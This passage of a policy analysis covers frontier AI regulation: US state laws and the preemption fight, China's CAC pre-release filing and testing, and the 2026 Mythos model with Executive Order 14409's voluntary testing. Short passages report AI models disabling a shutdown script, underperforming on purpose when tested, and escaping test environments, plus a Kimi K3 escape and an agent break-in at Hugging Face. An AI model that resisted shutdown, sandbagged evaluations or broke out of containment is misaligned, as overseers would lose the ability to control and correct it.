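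*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a think tank that generally favours free markets, compares the three laws and calls compulsory transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a reasonable defence of the choice made in 2025, but a weaker one of stopping at transparency, since legislators won't learn much about which detailed rules they need from confidential reports on a narrow set of incidents.

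### The fight over preemption

While the states were writing these laws, the federal government was trying to stop them. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed Trump's spending bill with a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state AI regulation. California's expert group published its final report while Congress was debating the bill. The group replied that "well-crafted policies" would let states meet their own needs and still leave room for federal action, according to Government Technology. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

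The idea of federal preemption of state AI laws soon returned. In the autumn, The Decoder's *California passes first sweeping AI safety law* reported that technology companies and investors were warning that state regulation could hurt American competitiveness, and that Senator Ted Cruz was promoting national policies that could override it. Supporters tried to attach preemption to the annual defence bill but failed in early December.

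Trump then acted alone, signing an order on 11 December 2025 titled Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence. It called for a single "minimally burdensome" standard in place of "50 discordant" state ones (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). Its best-known measure was an AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department to challenge state laws that conflict with federal policy (BakerHostetler, *Navigating the Emerging Federal-State AI Showdown*). Trump also told the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws within 90 days, threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states that had them, and asked his advisers to draft a law for Congress.

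An executive order cannot cancel a state law. According to JD Supra's *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force*, the Commerce Department must first identify and refer the law, the Justice Department must sue, and a court must grant an injunction. Until then, developers must keep complying. Congress could override state laws directly, and several bills before it in 2026 would do so.

The Justice Department's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), the memo that created the task force on 9 January, quotes Trump to explain the administration's reasoning. He argues that American companies must be free to innovate "without cumbersome regulation", and that a patchwork of 50 regimes makes compliance harder, "particularly for start-ups". A company that spends money and staff time complying with 50 regimes has less of both for competing abroad.

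The point about start-ups doesn't fit the frontier laws well, because their main duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The three laws also don't differ much so far. Davis Wright Tremaine calls them "substantially harmonized" and considers them a de facto national standard. Lawmakers quoted by Dougherty (2026) estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market, so a developer has good reason to follow their rules everywhere. SB 53 lets companies meet its incident-reporting duty by complying with an equivalent federal standard, if California has approved that standard for the purpose.

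The state laws also seem to slow companies little. SB 53's release report is due on the day of release, with no waiting period. In the terms of the 2013 race model, the laws don't impose a safety floor, because each company still chooses its own level of safety and only has to state it and keep to it, so the danger of a one-sided floor doesn't arise. Disclosure might still push competitors to hurry by showing how close the race is. SB 53 limits that danger by keeping the internal-use summaries confidential, and a release reveals much of a model's ability anyway.

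Supporters of preemption have a better case when it comes to future laws. New York and California already set different deadlines for incident reports, and Illinois will soon require audits that neither of them does. If California adopted Newsom's November proposals, a single state could cap automated AI research at the country's leading companies while their Chinese competitors continued theirs. Decisions with that much effect on national security arguably belong with the federal government. Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two of the Californian members of Congress who opposed SB 1047, told Mission Local after the Hugging Face break-in that they didn't regret opposing it, and Khanna still preferred federal regulation. These are arguments for a national safety rule, but removing the state laws before Congress has written one would leave American developers with hardly any binding duties specific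 to frontier models.

The administration's trade policy also weakens its claim that state disclosure rules endanger the American lead in AI. Three days before signing the order, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200, a powerful AI chip, to approved customers in China. Computing power is China's main shortage. Extra chips would probably help its developers far more than SB 53 slows American ones, even if the sales keep Chinese companies dependent on American hardware, as supporters argue.

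The Justice Department has so far challenged a different kind of state law. On 9 April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block a Colorado act that requires developers and users of AI to prevent "algorithmic discrimination", for example in hiring, and the department joined the case on 24 April. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* describes this as apparently the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the December order. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reports that Colorado's law was the only one the order singled out, and that the department did not say whether the case was part of the task force's work.

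*DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026) describes the case as part of a longer campaign against state rules that the administration believes could impede the country's ability to win the AI race. In court, the Justice Department instead alleged that Colorado's law violates the constitutional guarantee of equal protection because it requires companies to guard against unintended differences between groups while allowing some discrimination meant to promote diversity. That argument would be hard to use against SB 53, which regulates reports about weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

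States continued to enact AI laws despite the threat of litigation. Hochul signed the RAISE Act just over a week after Trump's order and signed the act's amendments in March. Illinois enacted its audit requirement ten weeks after the Justice Department went to court in Colorado.

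## China's checks before release, 2023 to 2026

China had been checking public chatbots before launch for more than a year when David Sacks complained in January 2025 that Biden's order held back American companies and not Chinese ones. American developers did not need permission to launch. But the Chinese check mostly concerns the content of a model's answers and hardly covers the dangers that SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice address, such as help with weapons or a loss of human control, so the claim that Chinese developers face no comparable rules is closer to the truth for those dangers.

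### Who has to file, and who decides

The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect on 15 August 2023. They apply to anyone who uses generative AI to produce text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China, including through an API. A provider must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities if its service has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". In a 2024 article for the newsletter ChinaTalk, *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, Bit Wise found that in practice this vague phrase covers all ordinary chatbots and image generators, and perhaps some products meant only for businesses.

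The measures refer to older rules on recommendation algorithms, which let a company file up to ten working days after launch. In interviews, Chinese lawyers who had guided AI companies through the process told the pseudonymous author that the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, had added a second, much harder procedure for generative AI.

In that procedure, a company first submits documents, including its own safety assessment, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. It also opens test accounts so officials can try the model before the public does. If the model's answers do not satisfy the CAC, the company adjusts the model and officials test it again, sometimes over several rounds. The lawyers disagreed about whether provincial offices run their own tests or just forward the documents to Beijing, and some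 said the CAC pays outside agencies to do the testing. The CAC has not published the testers' questions, but everyone Bit Wise interviewed expected content to be the main concern.

Scholars have disagreed about whether this process amounts to licensing. Angela Huyue Zhang, citing lawyers, wrote that many companies only had to register their assessments with local offices and did not need a licence. Matt Sheehan wrote that regulators ran the process more like a licensing regime, by withholding acceptance until a model satisfied them. Bit Wise's interviews fit Sheehan's description better, since the CAC can keep a product offline for as long as it likes. One lawyer pointed out that a company can't really fail, because it can always adjust the model and try again. The CAC can still block a launch by delaying it, and rarely has to refuse one outright. It publishes only successful filings, so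 outsiders can't tell how many companies are stuck or have given up.

The CAC gives no figure for how long filing takes. The only estimate is in *CAC Filing System* (2026), by the compliance consultancy Tech Jacks Solutions, which allows three to six months for a company that has developed its own model. A company that builds an app on someone else's filed model needs only a local registration. Several months is plausible for a procedure with provincial and national review and repeated testing, though a consultancy has some interest in making the process sound difficult.

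The filing system has grown quickly. Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List* lists 302 services filed by the end of 2024, 238 of them that year. By March 2025 there were 346, including DeepSeek's, according to China Daily's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025). A November notice from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), puts the total at 1,245 by 31 October 2026, plus 955 local registrations. In September and October alone, the CAC accepted 133 services, about twice as many as in all of 2023. Few of these can be frontier models, and some are features on mobile phones. The CAC is accepting about two services a day, so its officials probably examine most of them quickly.

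Foreign companies must file too. Apple completed a filing in November to offer its AI service on tablets and laptops in China, according to Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026). If a service run from abroad breaks the rules, the CAC can have it blocked. Officials can inspect providers in China and require them to explain their training data and algorithms, powers that SB 53 does not give California's officials. Penalties come mainly from existing laws on cybersecurity and data. Where those laws don't cover a breach, officials can warn the provider or order it to correct the breach, and can suspend the service if the provider refuses or the case is serious.

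### The test in numbers

*Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), the national standard for assessing these services, took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" in its number, GB/T 45654, marks it as recommended rather than compulsory. But it is meant to support filing, and a company that ignored it would have trouble persuading the CAC to accept a service.

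The standard lists 31 risks in five categories. Eight concern "socialist core values" and include inciting people to overthrow the state, harming the national image, and promoting terrorism, violence or pornography. Nine are types of discrimination. Five are commercial violations, such as infringing intellectual property, and seven are violations of other people's rights, such as privacy and reputation. The last two, inaccurate and unhelpful answers, matter mainly for sensitive services such as medical advice.

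| What the assessor checks | Size of the question bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether answers are free of the 31 risks | At least 2,000 | 1,000 questions graded by hand and 1,000 graded by software | At least 90% of answers, on each check |
| Whether the model refuses questions it should refuse | At least 500 | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Whether the model answers questions it should answer | At least 500 | 300 questions | No more than 5% refused |
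| Whether the training data is free of illegal or "unhealthy" content | Not applicable | For each type of data, 4,000 items by hand and 10% of the total by software | 96% by hand, 98% by software |

The main question bank must contain at least 50 questions on each of the 17 risks in the first two categories, politics and discrimination, and at least 20 on each of the other 14 risks. The first two categories therefore account for 850 of the minimum 1,130 questions, or about three-quarters. The company must update the bank every month.

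Without the limit on refusals, a model could score perfectly on safety by refusing every question. The questions a model should answer cover China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender, age and health. A developer therefore can't avoid political trouble by making its chatbot refuse to discuss politics.

Companies have a lot of influence over this test. They write their own question banks, although officials can ask different questions through the test accounts. DeepSeek, Alibaba, MiniMax and 01.AI helped draft the standard.

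### Dangers the test does not measure

None of the 31 risks is specifically about helping someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network. An assessor could perhaps fail an answer that gave such help, on the grounds that it endangers national security or is "other content prohibited by laws". But the standard requires no questions on these subjects, and its pass mark would be far too low for them, because a model can pass with 100 bad answers out of 1,000. That may be tolerable for biased remarks, but one good set of instructions for a weapon could cause a disaster.

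Parts of the standard go beyond content. Developers must look for backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour), audit their code for security flaws and watch for users trying to inject malicious instructions. They must also keep training systems separate from those that serve the public. These are sensible precautions against tampering and theft, but they don't measure what the model could do.

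*Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), from TC260, the national committee that writes cybersecurity standards, told developers to be careful with AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself. It also told them to focus on the risk that people would use AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons. It set no tests for any of these risks. The 2025 standard grew out of this document and is much more detailed, but it does not include these instructions.

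China's pre-release checks don't cover internal deployment, because Article 2 of the Interim Measures exempts companies that develop and use generative AI without offering it to the public. A Chinese company that had built Alder, the example model from the first section, could use it for months to write software and train its successor without filing anything. SB 53, by contrast, requires large developers to disclose how they manage internal use.

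The measures may not cover open-weight models, because they regulate services and never mention model weights. A company that posts its weights on a foreign site may therefore reach users around the world before the CAC has accepted its chatbot in China. Bit Wise thought some companies might launch products overseas first while they waited. This gap matters little for political censorship, since the CAC can still control what people in China see, but it matters much more for dangers such as hacking.

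Even the existing rules may be hard to enforce. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that translated the State Administration for Market Regulation's standard, added a note saying it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given the industry's "cutthroat competition" and rapid release of new models.

### Growing attention to loss of control

Chinese authorities have paid more attention to frontier dangers in their guidance than in their binding rules. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters article in The Straits Times, traces this attention through TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework. In the first version, in September 2024, TC260 said that future AI might obtain resources, replicate itself and compete with humans for control. In the second, a year later, it added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and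 made preventing loss of control one of the framework's principles. TC260 released the third version on 14 September 2026 under the CAC's guidance, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) says that several of these dangers have already occurred. It cites reports of models that disabled a shutdown script to keep working, deliberately performed worse when they detected a test, and broke out of a test environment into real outside systems. It says AI has begun to speed up its own improvement and that people need to watch whether the pace and direction of progress will escape human control. It also acknowledges that users can remove the safeguards from open-source models and that developers can't then repair every copy. This matters in China because its leading companies release many of their models as open source.

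The framework is guidance, and companies do not face fines for ignoring it. The same is broadly true of guidelines the CAC issued with other agencies in May 2026 for AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. Under these guidelines, developers should get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from an agent's misbehaviour, and users should keep the final decision. Chinese standards also allow developers to commission outside assessments, but The Straits Times notes that China has not proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies, which Anthropic has proposed.

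In July 2026 a research centre under the industry ministry began recruiting companies and experts to build a safety benchmark, saying that existing frameworks did not meet the need for a standard testing platform. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) lists its six dimensions as content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. The benchmark will cover 31 risks in five categories, the same numbers as in the 2025 standard, so it may largely repeat that list. It will add stress tests and attempts to get round a model's safeguards. Dangerous capability is not one of the six dimensions, although the centre could include deception in its test of value alignment.

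Chinese companies have recently done more than these rules require, though their earlier record was poor. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) cites an analysis of 857 model releases from 2021 to mid-September 2026, in which only 3.6% came with a published safety report. In the autumn, Tencent published an 81-page report on its Hy4 model that included outside evaluations of frontier risks, a first for a major Chinese company. DeepSeek hired outsiders to assess whether its V4 Pro model could escape human control. Z.ai reviewed the security of GLM 5.3 before releasing its weights in stages.

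Moonshot made the most concrete sacrifice. Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October, it removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. That cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, 2026). The released model still scored far higher than the previous model's 33%, because the removal cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement.

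Removing the material during training makes particular sense for an open-weight model, because users can more easily strip out a filter added afterwards. A skilled user could still teach the model some of what Moonshot left out. Moonshot had a recent warning in August, when its Kimi K3 got out of a UK AISI testing environment. The company kept its lead among open-weight models despite its restraint. This is a counterexample to the idea that any sacrifice for safety means falling behind, though hacking is one skill among many and Moonshot gave up only a little of it.

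### How rivalry acts on Beijing

Competition with the United States gives Chinese officials reasons to keep the rules light. The Interim Measures put equal emphasis on development and security, encourage companies to develop their own chips and algorithms, and are milder than the first draft. In August 2024, CAC head Zhuang Rongwen promised to improve the filing process and reduce companies' compliance costs. TC260's latest framework calls innovation the "first priority" of AI governance and lists other countries' export controls among the safety risks because they could cut off chips and software. On this reading, Beijing censors chatbots' public output but otherwise leaves its developers free to catch up with the United States.

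The same rivalry can also give China a reason to tighten its checks. On 13 September 2026 the Minister of State Security, Chen Yixin, wrote that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure, and called for much stronger AI security. Two months earlier, President Xi Jinping had said that AI should "always remain under human control". Officials have since announced plans for a law covering the whole life cycle of AI, which could in principle extend to internal use. Thorbecke adds that the Communist Party has its own reason to fear machines that nobody controls, whatever its officials say publicly about American alarmism.

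Chen's warning is weaker support for testing Chinese models than it first appears. A government that fears American hacking tools may strengthen its networks or build equally capable tools without examining its own developers more closely. Defenders also use capable models. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face analysed the intrusion with Z.ai's GLM-5.2 because more tightly restricted American models had been less useful. China can cite that case against the kind of limit that Moonshot accepted.

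So far the evidence fits the first reading better for binding rules and the second for guidance and company practice. The CAC kept its content checks through three years of intense competition, which suggests that Beijing will accept some delay for goals it cares about. Beijing has not yet treated the dangers listed in its own framework the same way. It has also resisted the idea that China should act alone. According to Free Press Journal's *China Calls For Global AI Governance Framework* (2026), it answered the warnings of September 2026 by saying that no single country or company could solve the problem and by backing a UN-led framework.

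The Chinese system also partly tests the American argument about delay. If filing takes three to six months, Chinese companies wait at least as long as they would for the three-month review considered in the first section, and they have stayed within a few months of the frontier. But the wait delays a product, while the company's researchers continue work on the next model and the company may release the current one abroad. A review that had to finish before internal use, or before anyone published the weights, would slow a developer more, though the Chinese experience gives little evidence of how much.

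Export controls could eventually impose some checks on models leaving China. On 16 October 2026 China proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models and agents. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not using them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The draft exempts technology that is already public and offers simpler licensing for open-source exports. The commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (ChinaTalk, 2026).

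An export licence would let officials stop a dangerous model before its weights left China, a power the Interim Measures do not clearly give them. Licensing would count as safety scrutiny only if officials examined the model's abilities before granting the licence. They could just as easily use licensing to keep valuable technology from American rivals. Open-source releases are the hardest to undo, but they would face the lightest check because their exports would follow a simpler route.

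## The Mythos model and voluntary federal testing, April to August 2026

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the first version of the model that would worry China's security minister that September. The company kept it from the public because it was so good at hacking, though no law required this. Within a month, the model had led the Trump administration, which had spent 2025 removing requirements on developers, to debate whether the government should approve such models before release. The administration settled on a voluntary testing system and kept most of the details secret.

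### Why Anthropic held the model back

Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model whose hacking ability came from its skill at writing and reasoning about code. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's makers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without detecting the flaw. The model also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers, to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of a machine.

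The same ability helps attackers and defenders. Anthropic expected other developers, perhaps including less careful ones, to reach this level before long, and it wanted defenders to have a head start. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could use it to find and fix flaws in their own software, and Anthropic paid for up to $100 million of usage. The company hoped to release models of similar ability more widely once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs.

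Anthropic also wrote that these hacking abilities were another reason why the United States and its allies "must maintain a decisive lead in AI technology", and that governments should help to assess the risks. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser until March, also reasoned from international rivalry but came to distrust even voluntary tests.

### How large the jump was

Sceptics accused Anthropic of exaggerating. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and distinguished the skill of finding a flaw from that of building an exploit for it.

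For exploits, Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking tests into one index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some people had judged the two models equal, partly because they used results from an earlier version of Mythos Preview and partly because both models scored near the maximum on the older tests.

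The gain in finding flaws is less clear. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws on public record was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing also brought a surge in spending on finding flaws, and older models might have found many of the same ones with the same budget. In curl, one of the most heavily checked software projects in the world, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws probably lies in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws matter.

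These figures also give a rough idea of how much time Anthropic's restriction could provide. If the earlier trend had continued, other models would have matched Mythos Preview's exploit skills around November 2026. Anthropic released a public version with extra safeguards in June.

### The argument over drug-style approval

The first reports of a change in policy came in early May. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) described a plan to make the Pentagon test models before federal, state and local governments used them. A day later CAISI, the federal testing unit, announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. It already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change from an approach that had put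 beating China first.

On 6 May Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, went much further in an interview on Fox Business. He said the administration was studying an order that would keep models that might create vulnerabilities from the public until they were "proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Federal News Network's *WH 'studying' AI security executive order* (2026). The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve a new medicine before anyone can sell it. A similar rule for AI would put the burden of proof on the developer, which matters most for unexplained risks.

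Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, posted the same day that the administration was "not in the business of picking winners and losers", according to Bloomberg Government's *Top Trump Aide Says Administration Won't Pick Winners in AI Race* (2026). She did not mention China. The think tank AEI also objected, arguing in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* that "AI models are not drugs". A drug trial tests one product for a stated use, while a general-purpose model has an open-ended list of uses. This is a good argument against a single verdict on whether a model is safe, but a weaker one against testing for hacking ability, since testers can already measure how often a model breaks into a practice network.

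By 21 May officials had drafted an order much milder than Hassett's idea. It would have let companies volunteer their most advanced models for testing up to 90 days before release, and Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated their support. Trump called off the signing a few hours before the ceremony. He told reporters that he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead", meaning the lead over China and everyone else, according to Fortune's *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI* (2026). He may also have had other reasons, since some of the people who spoke to Nextgov for *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) said that several chief executives couldn't get to Washington in time.

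Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had all called Trump shortly before. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) cites a Politico report that Sacks feared the voluntary tests would work as a licence in practice and slow releases, and that a later administration could make them compulsory. Musk and Zuckerberg had a stake in the outcome because their companies, xAI and Meta, build models that officials would have wanted to test. But more than 60 Trump supporters, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, had signed a letter that week asking him to test and approve powerful models before release.

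Trump also said the order "could have been a blocker". Görgen (2026), in *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal*, points out that the leaked draft doesn't support this, because it was voluntary and expressly ruled out licensing. Sacks worried about what such a system might become, which the draft's wording could not settle.

Twelve days later Trump signed a version that cut the 90 days to 30. In a post quoted by NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight*, Sacks called the change a "game changer" because companies could now comply "without delaying new model releases". He made the competitive argument most clearly on 8 June, again on Fox Business. With an "FDA for AI", he said, "I think we could lose this AI race to China", because America was "only six to nine months ahead" and "every month counts" (Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*).

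| | Hassett's idea, 6 May | Draft order, 21 May | Executive Order 14409, 2 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government access | Before release, for no stated period | Up to 90 days before release | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners |
| Compulsory? | Apparently | No | No |
| Testing agencies | None named | Mainly the National Security Agency, in secret | The Treasury and two security agencies, in secret |
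| Blocking power | Implied | None | None |

By Sacks's figures, if all progress stopped during a review, a 30-day wait would use up between a ninth and a sixth of the American lead, and a 90-day wait between a third and a half. But a wait before release, like China's, mainly delays a product. Sacks did not estimate how long an approval would take or how much it would slow research.

He did concede that Mythos was "at the level of a cyber weapon". In May he had also argued that Chinese models would have advanced hacking skills within six months, so the government should strengthen American systems and leave American companies alone. He was right that reviewing American models does not stop an attack with a Chinese one, but testing the strongest American models early is one of the better ways to learn which systems need strengthening.

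### Executive Order 14409

Most of the order that Trump signed on 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, concerns defence against hacking. It requires agencies to protect their own networks and make security tools easier to obtain for places such as rural hospitals and community banks. It also requires them to set up a clearinghouse to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes. Another section directs prosecutors to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers.

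Section 3 of the order sets out the testing system, which applies to any "covered frontier model". The order defines these models by hacking ability alone, with no compute threshold. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had 60 days to develop a classified set of tests and a score above which a model is covered. The NSA's director decides which models qualify. The three agencies had to consult the Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, about designing the system, but the director doesn't have to consult Commerce about individual models.

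Even a small model could qualify if it were good enough at hacking, but the order leaves out the other dangers that CAISI had tested for. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would not be covered.

Suppose the company that made Alder, the example model from the first section, takes part. It asks the government whether Alder is covered. If so, the company can give officials access for up to 30 days before it releases Alder to "other trusted partners". It also works with officials to choose those partners, partly to protect critical infrastructure. Terms on confidentiality, security and intellectual property apply to the government's access. Officials share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but no one is required to inform the public.

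The order's 30 days are counted back from a model's release to partners, so they can start much earlier than news reports often suggest. JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026), for example, describes them as coming before public release. Many of Anthropic's partners had been using Mythos Preview for several weeks before the April announcement, so a full 30-day review would have begun around February, months before any version reached the public. This makes the order better timed than rules tied to public release, but it still doesn't cover internal deployment, because a company that used Alder only for its own work would have no partner release to count back from.

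The order sets no pass mark and no penalty for companies that refuse to take part. If Alder proved alarmingly good at hacking, the company could still release it after the 30 days. Representative Don Beyer, a Democrat who co-chairs the congressional AI caucus, criticised the order for leaving companies free to do so. Biden's 2023 order required companies to report their own test results. Trump's order lets officials examine the model themselves, which gives them much better evidence, but only if the company agrees. Bills introduced in Congress since June would make such testing compulsory.

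Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". That restriction applies only to section 3. Section 5 leaves every department's existing legal powers intact, and the administration used one of those powers ten days later.

### A block by another route

On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5, the new public model, and Mythos 5, its less restricted version. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could comply only by switching both models off for everyone.

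The government used its export control powers and gave no detailed reasons. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it understood officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It said it had reviewed a demonstration, which revealed only a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, but outsiders can't judge who was right because, according to the company, the government offered only verbal evidence. The company repeated its view that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a legal process that is transparent and "grounded in technical facts".

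Fable 5 returned after some weeks with tighter safeguards. OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6, reportedly at the White House's request. *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (Londoño, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, called the result a "licensing system in disguise". Londoño opposes drug-style approval, but thinks the FDA at least follows an established process and must judge specific risks on technical grounds. Nobody outside the administration knew what had made Fable 5 too dangerous or what had made it safe again.

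Londoño also infers that companies that refuse the voluntary tests will probably face retaliation. The Fable case isn't evidence of this, because Anthropic says the government spent weeks helping to test the model's safeguards before launch. The case does suggest that a company can cooperate fully and still have its model blocked, which is almost as discouraging. Sacks's fear of a de facto licence looks more reasonable after June, although the government would have had its export powers without the order.

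The episode is also hard to reconcile with Trump's stated reason for dropping the May draft. To protect the American lead, he had rejected a voluntary 90-day review, but his administration then took two leading American models off the market for weeks without warning. Companies can plan for a review of known length much more easily than for a sudden order.

### CAISI stops publishing

CAISI had been the obvious agency to run the new tests, but the intelligence agencies wanted the work too. By early May, CAISI had carried out 40 evaluations with about 30 staff. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, called the agency "chronically underfunded". According to Görgen, CAISI removed the details of its new testing agreements from its website within days of announcing them.

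On 9 June Amrith Ramkumar reported in The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, that officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the report. The instruction came amid growing concern that people could misuse advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI would keep testing models and sharing the results within government. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. In its reply to the Journal, the White House did not deny the instruction and said only that many agencies were contributing to Trump's AI agenda.

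Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, objected to the pause on competitive grounds. In a letter to Cairncross and the president's science adviser, he asked them to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). Budd noted that the unit's public tests had compared Chinese models with American ones and exposed security flaws in DeepSeek's models, which helped American businesses avoid them.

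### The framework nobody outside can read

The agencies finished the voluntary framework by their 1 August deadline. *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (CBS News, 2026) reported that an official confirmed this two days later without giving details, and said the White House would discuss the framework with companies the next day. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The testing metrics were also secret, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026).

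CBS News (2026) reported that the White House had still not released the text by 10 September. At the end of that month, Trump and six AI companies signed a separate voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). In October, outside experts still had no public definition of a covered model.

It is also unclear which companies take part. The best evidence is CAISI's agreements with five developers, none of them Chinese: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. But these agreements predate the framework and don't prove that all five have joined it. Hale (2026) reports in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* that in late June the White House was pressing Meta to submit its models, as OpenAI, Google and others were doing.

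### Should the tests be secret?

There are good reasons to keep some of this confidential. A detailed test of hacking ability is partly a guide to hacking, and attackers could learn where to look from a published report that a model can break into a certain kind of system. Developers who know the test questions can train a model to do well or deliberately badly on them. Trade secrets need protection because officials may see an unreleased model months before competitors do. A company that expects its worst results to stay private also has less reason to hide them from the testers.

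These reasons apply mostly to the test questions and the unfixed flaws, and much less to the overall results or the rules of the system. Britain's AI Security Institute published results for the same model. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported a significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. As a compromise, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash of the details of flaws that still had no fix. A hash is a short code calculated from a document, and it lets anyone check later that the document hasn't changed. The NSA could publish a hash of its threshold, so that nobody could accuse it of changing the threshold for a favoured company.

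Secrecy also makes it hard to know whether the testers are competent. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, points out that the administration has cut CISA's staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials. Görgen adds that an intelligence agency's job is to protect the United States and doesn't include the safety of users elsewhere. In his view, the public can't rely on a secret NSA examination as a safety review.

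In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu tries to fix this without giving up classification. Liu objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody with the right expertise can catch a mistake. Liu would bring in federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as outside assessors. These centres already have secure buildings and qualified staff, and they don't depend on money from AI developers. Cleared officials would still make the final decision.

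This would probably catch some technical errors, but the assessors would be less independent than they appear. They work under contract to the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be checking part of their own sponsor. The public would still have to take the result on trust. Liu accepts that the extra step would take time and money, and a 30-day window leaves little room for it.

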